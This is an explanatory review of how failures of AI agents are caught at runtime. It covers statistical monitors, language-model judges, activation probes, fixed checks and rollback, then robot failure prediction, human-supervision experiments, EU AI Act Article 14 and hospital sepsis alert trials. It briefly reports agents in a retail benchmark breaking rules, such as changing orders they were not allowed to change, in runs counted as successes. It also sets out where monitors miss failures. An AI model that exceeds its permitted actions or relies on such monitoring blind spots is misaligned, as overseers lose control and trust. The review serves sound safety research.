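An agent may overlook a wrong result, or recognise a problem and carry on, so something outside it needs to raise the alarm. Researchers have tested four main designs. A statistical monitor learns the patterns of normal runs and raises an alarm when a run departs from them. A judge is a second language model that reads the agent's steps and decides whether something has gone wrong. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers the agent's model computes internally as it runs. A fixed check is ordinary code that tests one requirement, for example by recomputing a total from the data the agent received.

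Dubey tested every design except the probe, using 2,823 runs of agents built on small open models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes need access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. Dubey concedes that activations are a better signal than outward behaviour for anyone who has that access.

### Learning from healthy runs

Dubey's statistical monitor turns each step an agent takes into 43 numbers. Of these, 32 summarise the text, four describe how uncertain the model was about its words, and the other seven record details of the action, such as which tool the agent used, how long the tool took and whether it returned an error. A small network with fixed random connections carries a memory of earlier steps. Its last layer, the only part that is trained, learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's numbers. Training takes 1.7 seconds.

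At each step of a new run, the monitor computes its surprise by comparing its prediction error with the usual error on healthy runs. It adds up the surprise with the CUSUM rule, separately for text, uncertainty and actions, and uses the highest of the three sums as its score. In a single sum, the other 39 numbers would dilute a change in the four uncertainty numbers. Dubey recorded the highest score in each of a set of healthy runs and set the threshold so that only 5% of those scores exceeded it. The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step.

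Dubey then injected faults at known steps. The table shows the share of these faults that the monitor caught across nine datasets, some of which lacked certain types of fault.

| Injected failure | Share caught, by dataset |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% (at least 55% in seven of nine) |
| The agent drifts to another goal | 66–86% in four of five |
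| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

Loops and repeated errors change what the agent does, but an agent that receives the wrong document often behaves just as it would with the right one. Dubey added nine measurements of the content itself, such as whether a result resembles the query and whether its format is valid. These raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% and slightly improved detection of the behavioural failures. Plausible but wrong numbers remained undetectable because nothing in the run contradicted them.

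The monitor also needs time to accumulate evidence. It outperformed a simpler method that evaluates each step separately by 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the onset of failure, and by 40 points when there were at least nine. In a collection of runs from another research team, 61% of failures ended within three steps of onset. The monitor ranked those runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms at that rate would catch.

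Injected faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones. In 30 runs without injected faults, Dubey found 11 failures. In three of them, the agent made up a figure, and the monitor caught one of these. The monitor also tended to rank the failures as less suspicious than the healthy runs. In another seven failures, the agent stopped without answering, and a five-line program that checked for a missing answer caught all seven.

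As the theory section described, the monitor's performance fell to near chance when Dubey moved it to another model without recalibrating it. An operator who upgrades the model therefore needs new healthy runs before relying on the alarm again. The healthy runs also have to match the service in other ways, such as its tools, its response times and its temperature setting, which controls how random the model's choices are.

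### Recomputing the answer

Fixed checks need no healthy runs and no threshold. One of Dubey's checks recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent had actually received. Another confirmed that the agent had made every tool call the task required. Dubey compared them with the statistical monitor on the same runs:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
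| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey had written the checks after reading failures from these runs, so the checks had an advantage there. On 120 later runs with the checks unchanged, the totals caught 54% of failures and both checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. On another model family, the unchanged checks caught all 110 failures, with no false alarms in ten healthy runs.

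A check that raises no false alarms in 64 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.6%. At that rate, most alarms about rare failures would be wrong. The evidence is stronger for a third check, which compares each tool result with the forms that tool can return. It raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of one type of corrupted content, nearly always within one step of when the corruption began.

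The big limitation is that someone has to know in advance what a correct answer must satisfy. Dubey's tasks had totals to add up and a known list of required calls. There is much less to recompute when an agent writes a market analysis or negotiates with a supplier.

### Judges, outcomes and rules

A language model can judge work that no formula can score, but Dubey's measurements show that it may judge less accurately than expected. Dubey planned a system that would call a judge only about suspicious steps, and assumed that the judge would catch 90% of failures and raise false alarms on 2% of healthy cases. When tested, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. In simulation, the system kept 82% of the detection achieved by judging every step when the judge had the assumed rates. With the measured rates it kept 43%, though it still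 made only about 6% as many judge calls.

The judge and the statistical monitor missed different failures. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases of corrupted context, while the monitor caught every case of corrupted context in the same dataset. Using both would therefore catch more failures than using either alone, but it would also produce both sets of false alarms.

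*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on runs labelled only as successes or failures. After each step, the monitor estimates how likely the run is to fail, without calling a language model. At a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, it caught 56% to 93% of failing runs across four benchmarks. On average, its first alert came with 15% to 39% of the run still to go, compared with 3% to 12% for older methods. A much larger language model, used as a judge without training examples, ranked the runs no better than a simple statistical method.

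PrefixGuard needs labelled failures, which a new service may not have, and Huang and colleagues did not test it on unfamiliar tasks or agents. Labels based on outcomes can also miss bad behaviour. Of 265 retail runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, 21 broke a rule, for example by changing an order whose status no longer allowed it. Those labels do not teach a monitor to flag such runs.

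Monitors that apply rules about behaviour can also miss failures. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent with LivePlan, a monitor that gives advice when it detects set patterns in the agent's actions. The agent failed 152 of 300 software repair tasks, and LivePlan never triggered in 35 of those failures. In these runs the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, written a faulty repair or fixed only part of the problem, but its sequence of actions looked like normal work.

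### Equal accuracy, different warning

A monitor that catches nearly every failure may still catch them too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called PREWARN that separates three tasks: classifying a finished response as a failure, detecting a failure in progress, and warning before a failure begins. The test requires the start of every failure to be marked and the alarm threshold to be set beforehand.

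De Negri and colleagues applied it to language models that get stuck repeating themselves until they reach their length limit. They used three open models and sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. A human reviewer checked where each loop began in the test responses. The researchers trained probes to give high scores from 256 tokens (word fragments) before the loop onward. Each probe took a weighted sum of the activations at one layer of the model.

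The table compares monitors set to raise false alarms on 5% of healthy responses. All of them caught at least 99% of the loops.

| Monitor | Model | AUROC | First alarm before onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at the length limit | Apertus | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
| Measure of repeated text | Apertus | 0.998 | 27% | 230 tokens after |
| Probe | Apertus | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
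| Probe | Llama | 0.999 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Probe | Mistral | 0.992 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The rule in the top row raises an alarm when a response reaches the length limit, regardless of its text. Every looping response reaches the limit and few healthy ones do, so the rule's AUROC is almost perfect, but the alarm comes too late to save anything. AUROC doesn't reflect this delay because it uses only the highest score in each response, wherever that score occurs.

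The problem remains when all the candidates are probes. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by AUROC and by the share of the 256 tokens before onset that each one flagged. The two rankings correlated only weakly (0.33). At one layer, the probe with the highest AUROC flagged less than a third as many of these tokens as the probe that flagged the most.

The probes' early warnings may depend partly on response length, since loops usually began after healthy responses would have ended. On prompts from new sources, the probes raised an alarm before onset for only 20% of Llama's loops, down from 59%. The experiment covers only repetition in text, so it doesn't show that a probe could warn before an agent deletes the wrong file, an error that may have no build-up.

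PrefixGuard measures an alert's lead time back from the end of the run, because its data do not mark when each failure began. An alert raised with a third of the run left may therefore come before the mistake or long after it.

### From an alarm to a repair

Few of these tests show whether an alarm leads to recovery. Dubey measured this on 55 runs with wrong answers, mostly caused by arithmetic errors, that the fixed checks had flagged. A program returned each run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there. Dubey varied what the agent was told and averaged three repeats:

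| Information given after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None (a fresh attempt) | 16% |
| An instruction to check the work again | 36% |
| Which check had failed | 45% |
| Which check had failed, with the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The fresh attempts show how much of the recovery was luck. Only the 45% result remained clearly better than 16% after Dubey corrected for testing several methods. The method behind it raised the share of all 120 runs that ended correctly from 52% to 73%, using about one extra model call per run. It damaged no correct runs because the checks had flagged none of them.

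The hint with values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, yet agents recovered no more often than when told only which check had failed. With so few runs, the gap between 45% and 36% could be due to chance, but the result suggests that an alarm can be useful without supplying the answer.

In 25 further runs with injected faults, retrying repaired only goal drift, in four of five cases. Retrying can't fix a broken tool. For loops, the alarm helped by ending the run after 10 steps instead of 30. Rollback restored only the conversation, so it would not return a payment the agent had already sent.

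Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct comparison in *Sentry*. Their monitor, a language model, reads the agent's last five steps and, when it diagnoses a failure, gives the agent advice based on earlier successful recoveries. At 200 such points, Ji and colleagues copied the agent's state and let one copy continue with the advice and the other without it. The advised copies recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases, and the others in 33.5%. The advised copy finished with a better score in 74 pairs, the same score in 101 and a worse one in 25.

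Sentry used its own verifier to judge whether the agent had recovered, and the verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 82% of the time. The final scores are better evidence because they don't depend on that verifier. They also show that one intervention in eight left the agent worse off. On a simulated shopping site, intervening without first checking whether the agent needed help reduced its average reward from 0.170 to 0.136. The complete system reached 0.468.

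Cadence adjusts how often it inspects the agent. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues had a monitor give advice at fixed intervals. Among 155 tasks that the agent had failed alone, the agent solved 24% when the monitor inspected it every three steps and 14% when the monitor inspected it every 15. Among the 145 tasks it had solved alone, the agent still solved at least 88% at every interval, so frequent inspection of those tasks mostly added work for the monitor. Cadence therefore waits longer after each inspection that finds the run going well and returns to short intervals after a serious problem. It can also discard a bad step before the agent carries it out.

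With Cadence, one coding agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it had alone, and another solved 47 more. These gains are large, but they may not all come from catching failures. Some failed tasks would probably succeed on any second attempt, as 16% did in Dubey's test. Cadence also does more than raise alarms, since it gives advice at every inspection, even when nothing is wrong. In the preliminary experiment, the adviser was a stronger model than the agent.

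### Alarm times for robots

Timing also matters for robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations, and their mistakes are harder to undo. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a detector that measures how unfamiliar the camera images are and how much the robot's possible next movements differ from one another. They calibrated it on 10 or 50 successful runs per task and tested it on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape.

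| Alarm rule | Failures flagged | False alarms | Average alarm time, as a share of the maximum run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures high, sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both measures high, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either measure high, sensitive thresholds | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last rule's alarms appear extremely early only because it flags almost every run. Römer and colleagues also found that summing scores from the start of a run tended to identify failures by their length, much like the length rule in PREWARN. FIPER's alarm times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how many alarms came before the onset.

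*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compared a probe's alarms with a human operator's reaction. In a stove task on a physical robot, the best monitor flagged 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. That would be enough time for an automatic stop, but drivers in simulators typically need longer to take over after an alert.

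Calibration is as fragile for robots as it is for Dubey's agents. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) note in *SAFECAST* that thresholds set in tidy scenes can become unreliable with clutter, new lighting or reworded instructions. They improved detection in simulation and on a physical robot by adding such disturbances to the training and calibration runs. In one of the physical tests, however, flagging every run would have scored higher than their monitor on F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

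An early, accurate alarm is useless if the robot can do nothing about the failure. *RESCUE* searched 66 simulated failures for any saved point from which the robot had roughly an even chance of success. Continuing from such a point could have rescued 14 of the failures. Adding a scripted manoeuvre, in which the robot pauses, releases the object if necessary and pulls back, raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response would have had a good chance, however early the alarm came.

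The robot can also stop and start again, but then a false alarm wastes a good attempt. If a detector catches every failure, the highest false alarm rate at which stopping still saves time is:

(p ÷ (1 − p)) × (time saved per failure ÷ time lost per false alarm)

Suppose an agent fails once for every six successes, stopping a failed attempt saves 10 seconds, and a false alarm wastes 60 seconds on the reset and the new attempt. The monitor then saves time overall only if it raises false alarms on fewer than 1/6 × 1/6, or about 2.8%, of the attempts that would have succeeded. Using its own values for savings and losses, *RESCUE* reports limits of 2.0 to 3.3% for an ideal detector that recognises every failure immediately. The usual measures of accuracy and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms was clearly better than never intervening in none of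 15 comparisons that counted these savings and losses.

This calculation counts only time. If a failed attempt could injure someone, a much higher false alarm rate would be worth paying for.

### Matching monitoring to the stakes

Partnership on AI bases its case for real-time failure detection on such differences in cost, using the three factors named in the first section: stakes, reversibility and the agent's freedom. Its 2025 report rates the stakes as high for agents that handle financial data or change critical code, and low for agents that schedule meetings or summarise documents. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so applying the strictest version everywhere would be expensive. Badly calibrated monitoring may also overwhelm the people who receive its alerts.

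The report recommends layers of controls before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. It bases this on experience in other safety-critical industries rather than on trials with agents, but the tests of agents also support layering, since checks, judges and statistical monitors miss different failures. Designers should also consider whether an action can be reversed when choosing among them. A statistical monitor that adds up evidence over several steps would be too late to stop a bank transfer.

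*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) says that engineering budgets, not risk, currently decide what companies monitor. It recommends that companies log only what is useful and monitor high-stakes agents most heavily. It cites Anthropic as an example of how to reduce the computing that monitoring requires. Anthropic ran a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged, which cut the computing overhead of a filter on its models' output from 23% to about 1%. However, the heavier check never runs on failures that the light one misses. If LivePlan were the light check, the 35 failed coding tasks that never triggered it would not have received the heavier check.

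Srikumar and Nguyen also answer the objection that developers should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They accept that restrictions matter but argue that designing them requires someone to predict the failures. Fixed checks also require such predictions, and monitors that work without predictions raise more false alarms.

Sorting alerts by severity can reduce reviewers' work. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) monitored 220 runs of an early-stage auditing system. Their rules sent 243 serious findings to people and logged 10,210 minor ones automatically, so a reviewer would see about one finding per run instead of nearly 50. But the monitors couldn't distinguish runs with deliberately inserted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference, so the findings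 would not have shown reviewers which documents contained the errors.

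## Experiments with people who supervise AI agents

When no monitor raises an alarm, the person who gave the agent its task is often the last one who can catch a failure. In 2026, three research teams tested how well people catch these failures, using agents that wrote code, searched the web or filled in a spreadsheet.

### Hidden and visible defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to build small Python functions with a coding agent that wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before participants could hand in a function, it had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

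Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a hidden defect that passed the checks. In the remaining two, it had an exposed defect that failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues give no rate for exposed defects and say only that participants "readily identified" them. A rate would mean little, because the comment pointed to the problem and participants couldn't move on until the checks passed. The experiment therefore can't measure how much an alert raises the fix rate above 39%.

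In 34 of the 43 tasks where a hidden defect remained (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Most had also done some checking of their own:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
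| Produced a result that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never produced a result that would have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work might not. In five other failures, participants produced a result that revealed the defect but didn't see what it meant, much like the agents in *AgentAbstain* that overlooked an impossible location record.

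Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, so the 39% average applies only to this set of defects. The advanced programmers fixed 57% and the beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successful from unsuccessful oversight, and eye movements did so unreliably. A system that used these signals to warn inattentive supervisors would probably raise many false alarms.

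### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an exposed one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful and that a single success undoes the effect.

The evidence for this is weak. The 24 tasks came from twelve people and the 11 from only six. The figures also don't fit the explanation well. Participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before an exposed one, so if the extra care had worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since they add up to 13 defects fixed after a visible failure, but the paper's overall rate of 40% for the same 35 tasks implies 14. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles.

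Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants for longer. Halfway through the session, they saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were better at recognising defects, though they didn't check more often. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, just as feedback left trust ratings unchanged in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment.

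Practice could explain part of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. When developers approve faulty code at work, they rarely find out so quickly.

### Showing the agent's steps

A person who reviews an agent's work needs to see what it did, but a full record can be too long to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues looked for a better display in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, a description of every action and screenshots.

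In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Many participants found the record long and repetitive.

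The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written summary with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as whether the family lived in Washington state.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
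|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. But participants' explanations are also evidence against the flowchart approach, because several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake within one step, which a display of the plan would not show.

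For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links between them. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with one like the original. Half the answers were wrong.

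| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when a wrong answer was caught | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when a wrong answer was accepted (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper does not report how many wrong answers people accepted, but its averages imply the counts. Based on those counts, accuracy rose slightly because people rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one, not because they caught more errors. The new display helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner, but made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With 11 judgements in each group, the size of the confidence effect is very uncertain.

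The green ticks may explain the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Such a tick adds no independent evidence and makes the mistake look verified. Ticks based on fixed checks, such as Dubey's recalculated totals, would be more useful where such checks exist.

Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, and many did. This may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday use.

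### Signalling to someone who is busy

People often start an agent and then turn to other work. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how to keep them informed. Thirty people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet in the background. The researchers had the agent make two errors in each column of 16 scores. Participants earned 3 points for each correct score in the spreadsheet and lost 12 for each wrong one. They also earned 1 point for each correct arithmetic answer and lost 1 for each wrong one.

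Everyone worked for two eight-minute sessions under each of four conditions:

- They did both tasks without an agent.
- The agent reported its progress in an ordinary chat window.
- A small panel that was always visible added short text summaries to the chat.
- Sidekick added a coloured status window and replays to the chat.

Sidekick's window shows a one-sentence summary and a small screenshot. After each action, an AI model compares the screen before and after to judge whether the action worked. The window is green at first and turns yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. When the window turns red, Sidekick pauses the agent. When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick plays a narrated replay of the agent's actions, and the agent waits until the replay ends.

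| | No agent | Chat | Chat and text panel | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet errors | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |

Sidekick roughly halved the errors compared with chat alone. Replacing a wrong score with a right one is worth 15 points, so 1.2 fewer errors account for 18 of the 20 points that people gained on the spreadsheet. People did about equally well at arithmetic in all three conditions with an agent. They didn't check on the agent significantly more often or for longer with Sidekick, so it seems to have made each check more useful. Sidekick's lead over chat in total score was not statistically significant.

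The text panel did not improve on chat, and people did not score significantly higher with it than with no agent. One participant said it was impossible to read the text and calculate at the same time. The panel also never changed colour, which another participant said "made it seem everything was fine". A status display that cannot signal a problem may be worse than none, because people can take its steady appearance as a sign that they don't need to check.

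Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick as a whole, so it is unclear which feature helped. Twenty-one participants praised the colours. But the window turns yellow only after four failed actions in a row, so a single wrong score would probably not change it. The screenshots and replays may have done more than the colours to reveal the planted errors. Some participants found the display distracting and preferred the plain chat.

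The benefit might be smaller in ordinary work. Participants knew that the agent made mistakes, and the scoring gave them a strong reason to look for errors. People whose agent rarely fails would have less reason to watch the window or sit through a replay.

Keeping track of agents is also easier than correcting them. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers a planning tool and a dashboard for running several coding agents at once. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and found the agents easier to track, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them. Even an explicit warning may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite a study in which 56% of developers accepted harmful code despite a monitor's warning.

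### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to monitor the system so they can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

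These requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists late technical standards among its reasons. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

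Most of the agents in these experiments would fall outside the high-risk category, but the people supervising them faced the problem that Article 14 describes. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could read the code, run it and question the agent, and they knew that the automatic checks were incomplete. They had the means to detect unexpected performance, which may be all that Article 14 requires, yet they fixed only 39% of the hidden defects.

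Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, because participants stayed confident even after seeing their own failures. A stop button helps only if someone notices that the system needs stopping. Sidekick's automatic pause doesn't depend on a person noticing, but it works only for failures that its AI model detects.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of failures that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist and an experiment could give opposite results. Magentic-UI's new display would do well on a checklist that included clear requirements, stated assumptions and links to evidence, but people accepted as many wrong answers with it as with the original.

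These experiments were much too small to be a reliable test. With each display, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 74%, researchers would need nearly 90 judgements of wrong answers for each display, even if every judgement were independent.

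## Hospital trials: whether alerts save lives

The experiments with people who supervise AI agents each had at most a few dozen participants, and nobody was hurt when participants missed an error. Hospitals have tested alerts on tens of thousands of patients and counted the deaths. Researchers can switch an alert on for randomly chosen wards or patients, so any difference in deaths beyond chance should come from the alert and what staff do about it. They can also run the same program on the other wards without showing staff the alerts, to see which patients it would have flagged. Deaths can also be counted without relying on staff's opinions of the alert.

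### From the patient record to antibiotics

Most of these studies are about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that sepsis caused 11 million deaths in 2017, about a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, but crowded hospitals often recognise sepsis late.

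The alert in SCREEN, a Saudi trial by Arabi and colleagues (2024), is a simple example. Nurses entered their observations in the patient's electronic record, and a program checked them for three danger signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. If two appeared within 12 hours, the program sent a "possible sepsis alert" to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the patient's medical team. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required the bedside nurse and a doctor to acknowledge the alert. They then examined the patient and decided whether to order blood tests, fluids and antibiotics. Other systems replace the three signs with a machine-learning estimate of risk, but the later steps are much the same.

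### Why before-and-after studies flatter alerts

Kim and colleagues combined 22 studies of emergency departments, covering 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, patients were 19% less likely to die where there was an alert system (relative risk 0.81). The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.71 to 0.91. At the studies' average death rate of 14%, a 19% reduction would mean nearly three fewer deaths per 100 patients.

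Only one of the 22 studies assigned patients at random. Many of the others compared patients treated before and after a hospital introduced its alert. Most hospitals also had a treatment protocol for staff to follow after an alert, so the protocol may explain some of the improvement.

An alert can also change who is diagnosed with sepsis, which can lower the death rate among sepsis patients without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients, of whom 20 die. After it installs an alert, staff also diagnose 50 milder cases that they used to record as ordinary infections. If two of those 50 patients die and the alert changes no patient's outcome, the death rate among sepsis patients still falls from 20% to 14.7% (22 of 150), a relative risk of 0.73.

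Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, found signs of this in England. When hospitals introduced a screening tool, they recorded more cases of sepsis and more deaths among those cases, but a smaller share of the patients died. The researchers therefore studied everyone admitted with a bacterial infection that can cause sepsis, covering about 718,000 admissions to four NHS trusts, organisations that each run several hospitals. The table shows the change in the odds of death, adjusted for existing trends and differences between patients.

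| Trust | What it introduced | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper screening tool | 0.93 (0.82–1.05) |
| B | Digital alert | 0.96 (0.88–1.05) |
| C | Digital alert with a different algorithm | 0.83 (0.75–0.91) |
| D | Electronic records, but no sepsis tool | 1.27 (1.01–1.61) |

Before these adjustments, deaths had fallen in all three trusts with a screening tool. After them, only Trust C showed a clear overall fall, although older patients seemed to benefit in Trusts A and B. Patients with bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, whom a sepsis tool should not help, showed no clear improvement in any trust.

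Honeyford and colleagues think the apparent 27% rise in the odds of death at Trust D came from changes in how staff recorded diagnoses. If a change in record-keeping can have an effect that large, the 17% fall at Trust C could also have a cause other than the alert.

### What the randomised trials found

Random assignment removes most of these problems. The table shows five trials that tested different kinds of alert.

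| Trial | Assigned at random | Size | Result with the alert, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN, Saudi Arabia | Wards, by start date | 60,055 patients | Relative risk of death 0.85 (0.77–0.93), adjusted |
| CONCERN, United States | Hospital units | 60,893 hospital stays | Hazard ratio for death 0.64 (0.53–0.78), adjusted |
| Heart-trace warning, Taiwan | Patients | 15,965 patients | 3.6% died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% |
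| Sepsis flag and pharmacist message, United States | Patients | 598 patients | Median time to antibiotics 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 |
| Machine-learning sepsis alert, Thailand | Staff shifts | 574 patients | 68.4% had antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% |

In SCREEN, all 45 wards began with the alert hidden. The researchers then made it visible on five more wards every two or three months, in random order, until every ward had it. The 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care trials, points out that the raw death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones.

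This is probably because most patients with visible alerts came later in the trial, during the pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of them had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the control group. The trial design includes adjusting for time, since the fair comparison is between wards in the same month. But the result then depends on how well a statistical model separated the alert's effect from the pandemic's.

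The estimated benefit also looks large compared with the change in treatment. The trial's figure of one life saved for every 206 patients screened implies about 140 lives saved on the wards with visible alerts. On those wards, 14.4% of the patients the program flagged received fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% on the other wards, and 80.8% started new antibiotics, compared with 72.2%. This means about 330 more patients received early fluids and 370 more started antibiotics. Saving 140 lives by treating so few more people would be remarkable, though staff may also have treated flagged patients sooner or watched them more closely.

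SCREEN also found possible harms. Patients on wards with visible alerts had 20% higher odds of starting dialysis (11% to 31%) and 30% higher odds of a new *C. difficile* infection (3% to 65%), a gut infection that antibiotics can trigger. Emergency resuscitation calls also rose. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics.

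CONCERN estimates a patient's risk from the way nurses keep their records. A nurse who is worried about a patient checks on them more often and writes more notes, sometimes before the vital signs change much. A machine-learning model turns these patterns into an hourly risk score, which appears as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. Every nurse and doctor on the team can see the icon, but it does not interrupt anyone.

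Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the CONCERN early warning system for a year in 74 units of four hospitals (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025). Patients died in 181 of 33,024 stays with CONCERN and 265 of 27,869 without it. The hazard ratio was 0.64, meaning that at any given time, patients in units with CONCERN were 36% less likely to die.

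That is a very large effect for a coloured icon, and the way the researchers counted deaths may have exaggerated it. They followed each patient only until the first serious event, so a death after an unexpected transfer to intensive care did not count. Such transfers were 25% more likely with CONCERN (9% to 43%). But allowing for group sizes, there were about 60 more transfers and 130 fewer deaths than expected, so even if all 60 patients had later died, they would account for less than half of the difference in deaths.

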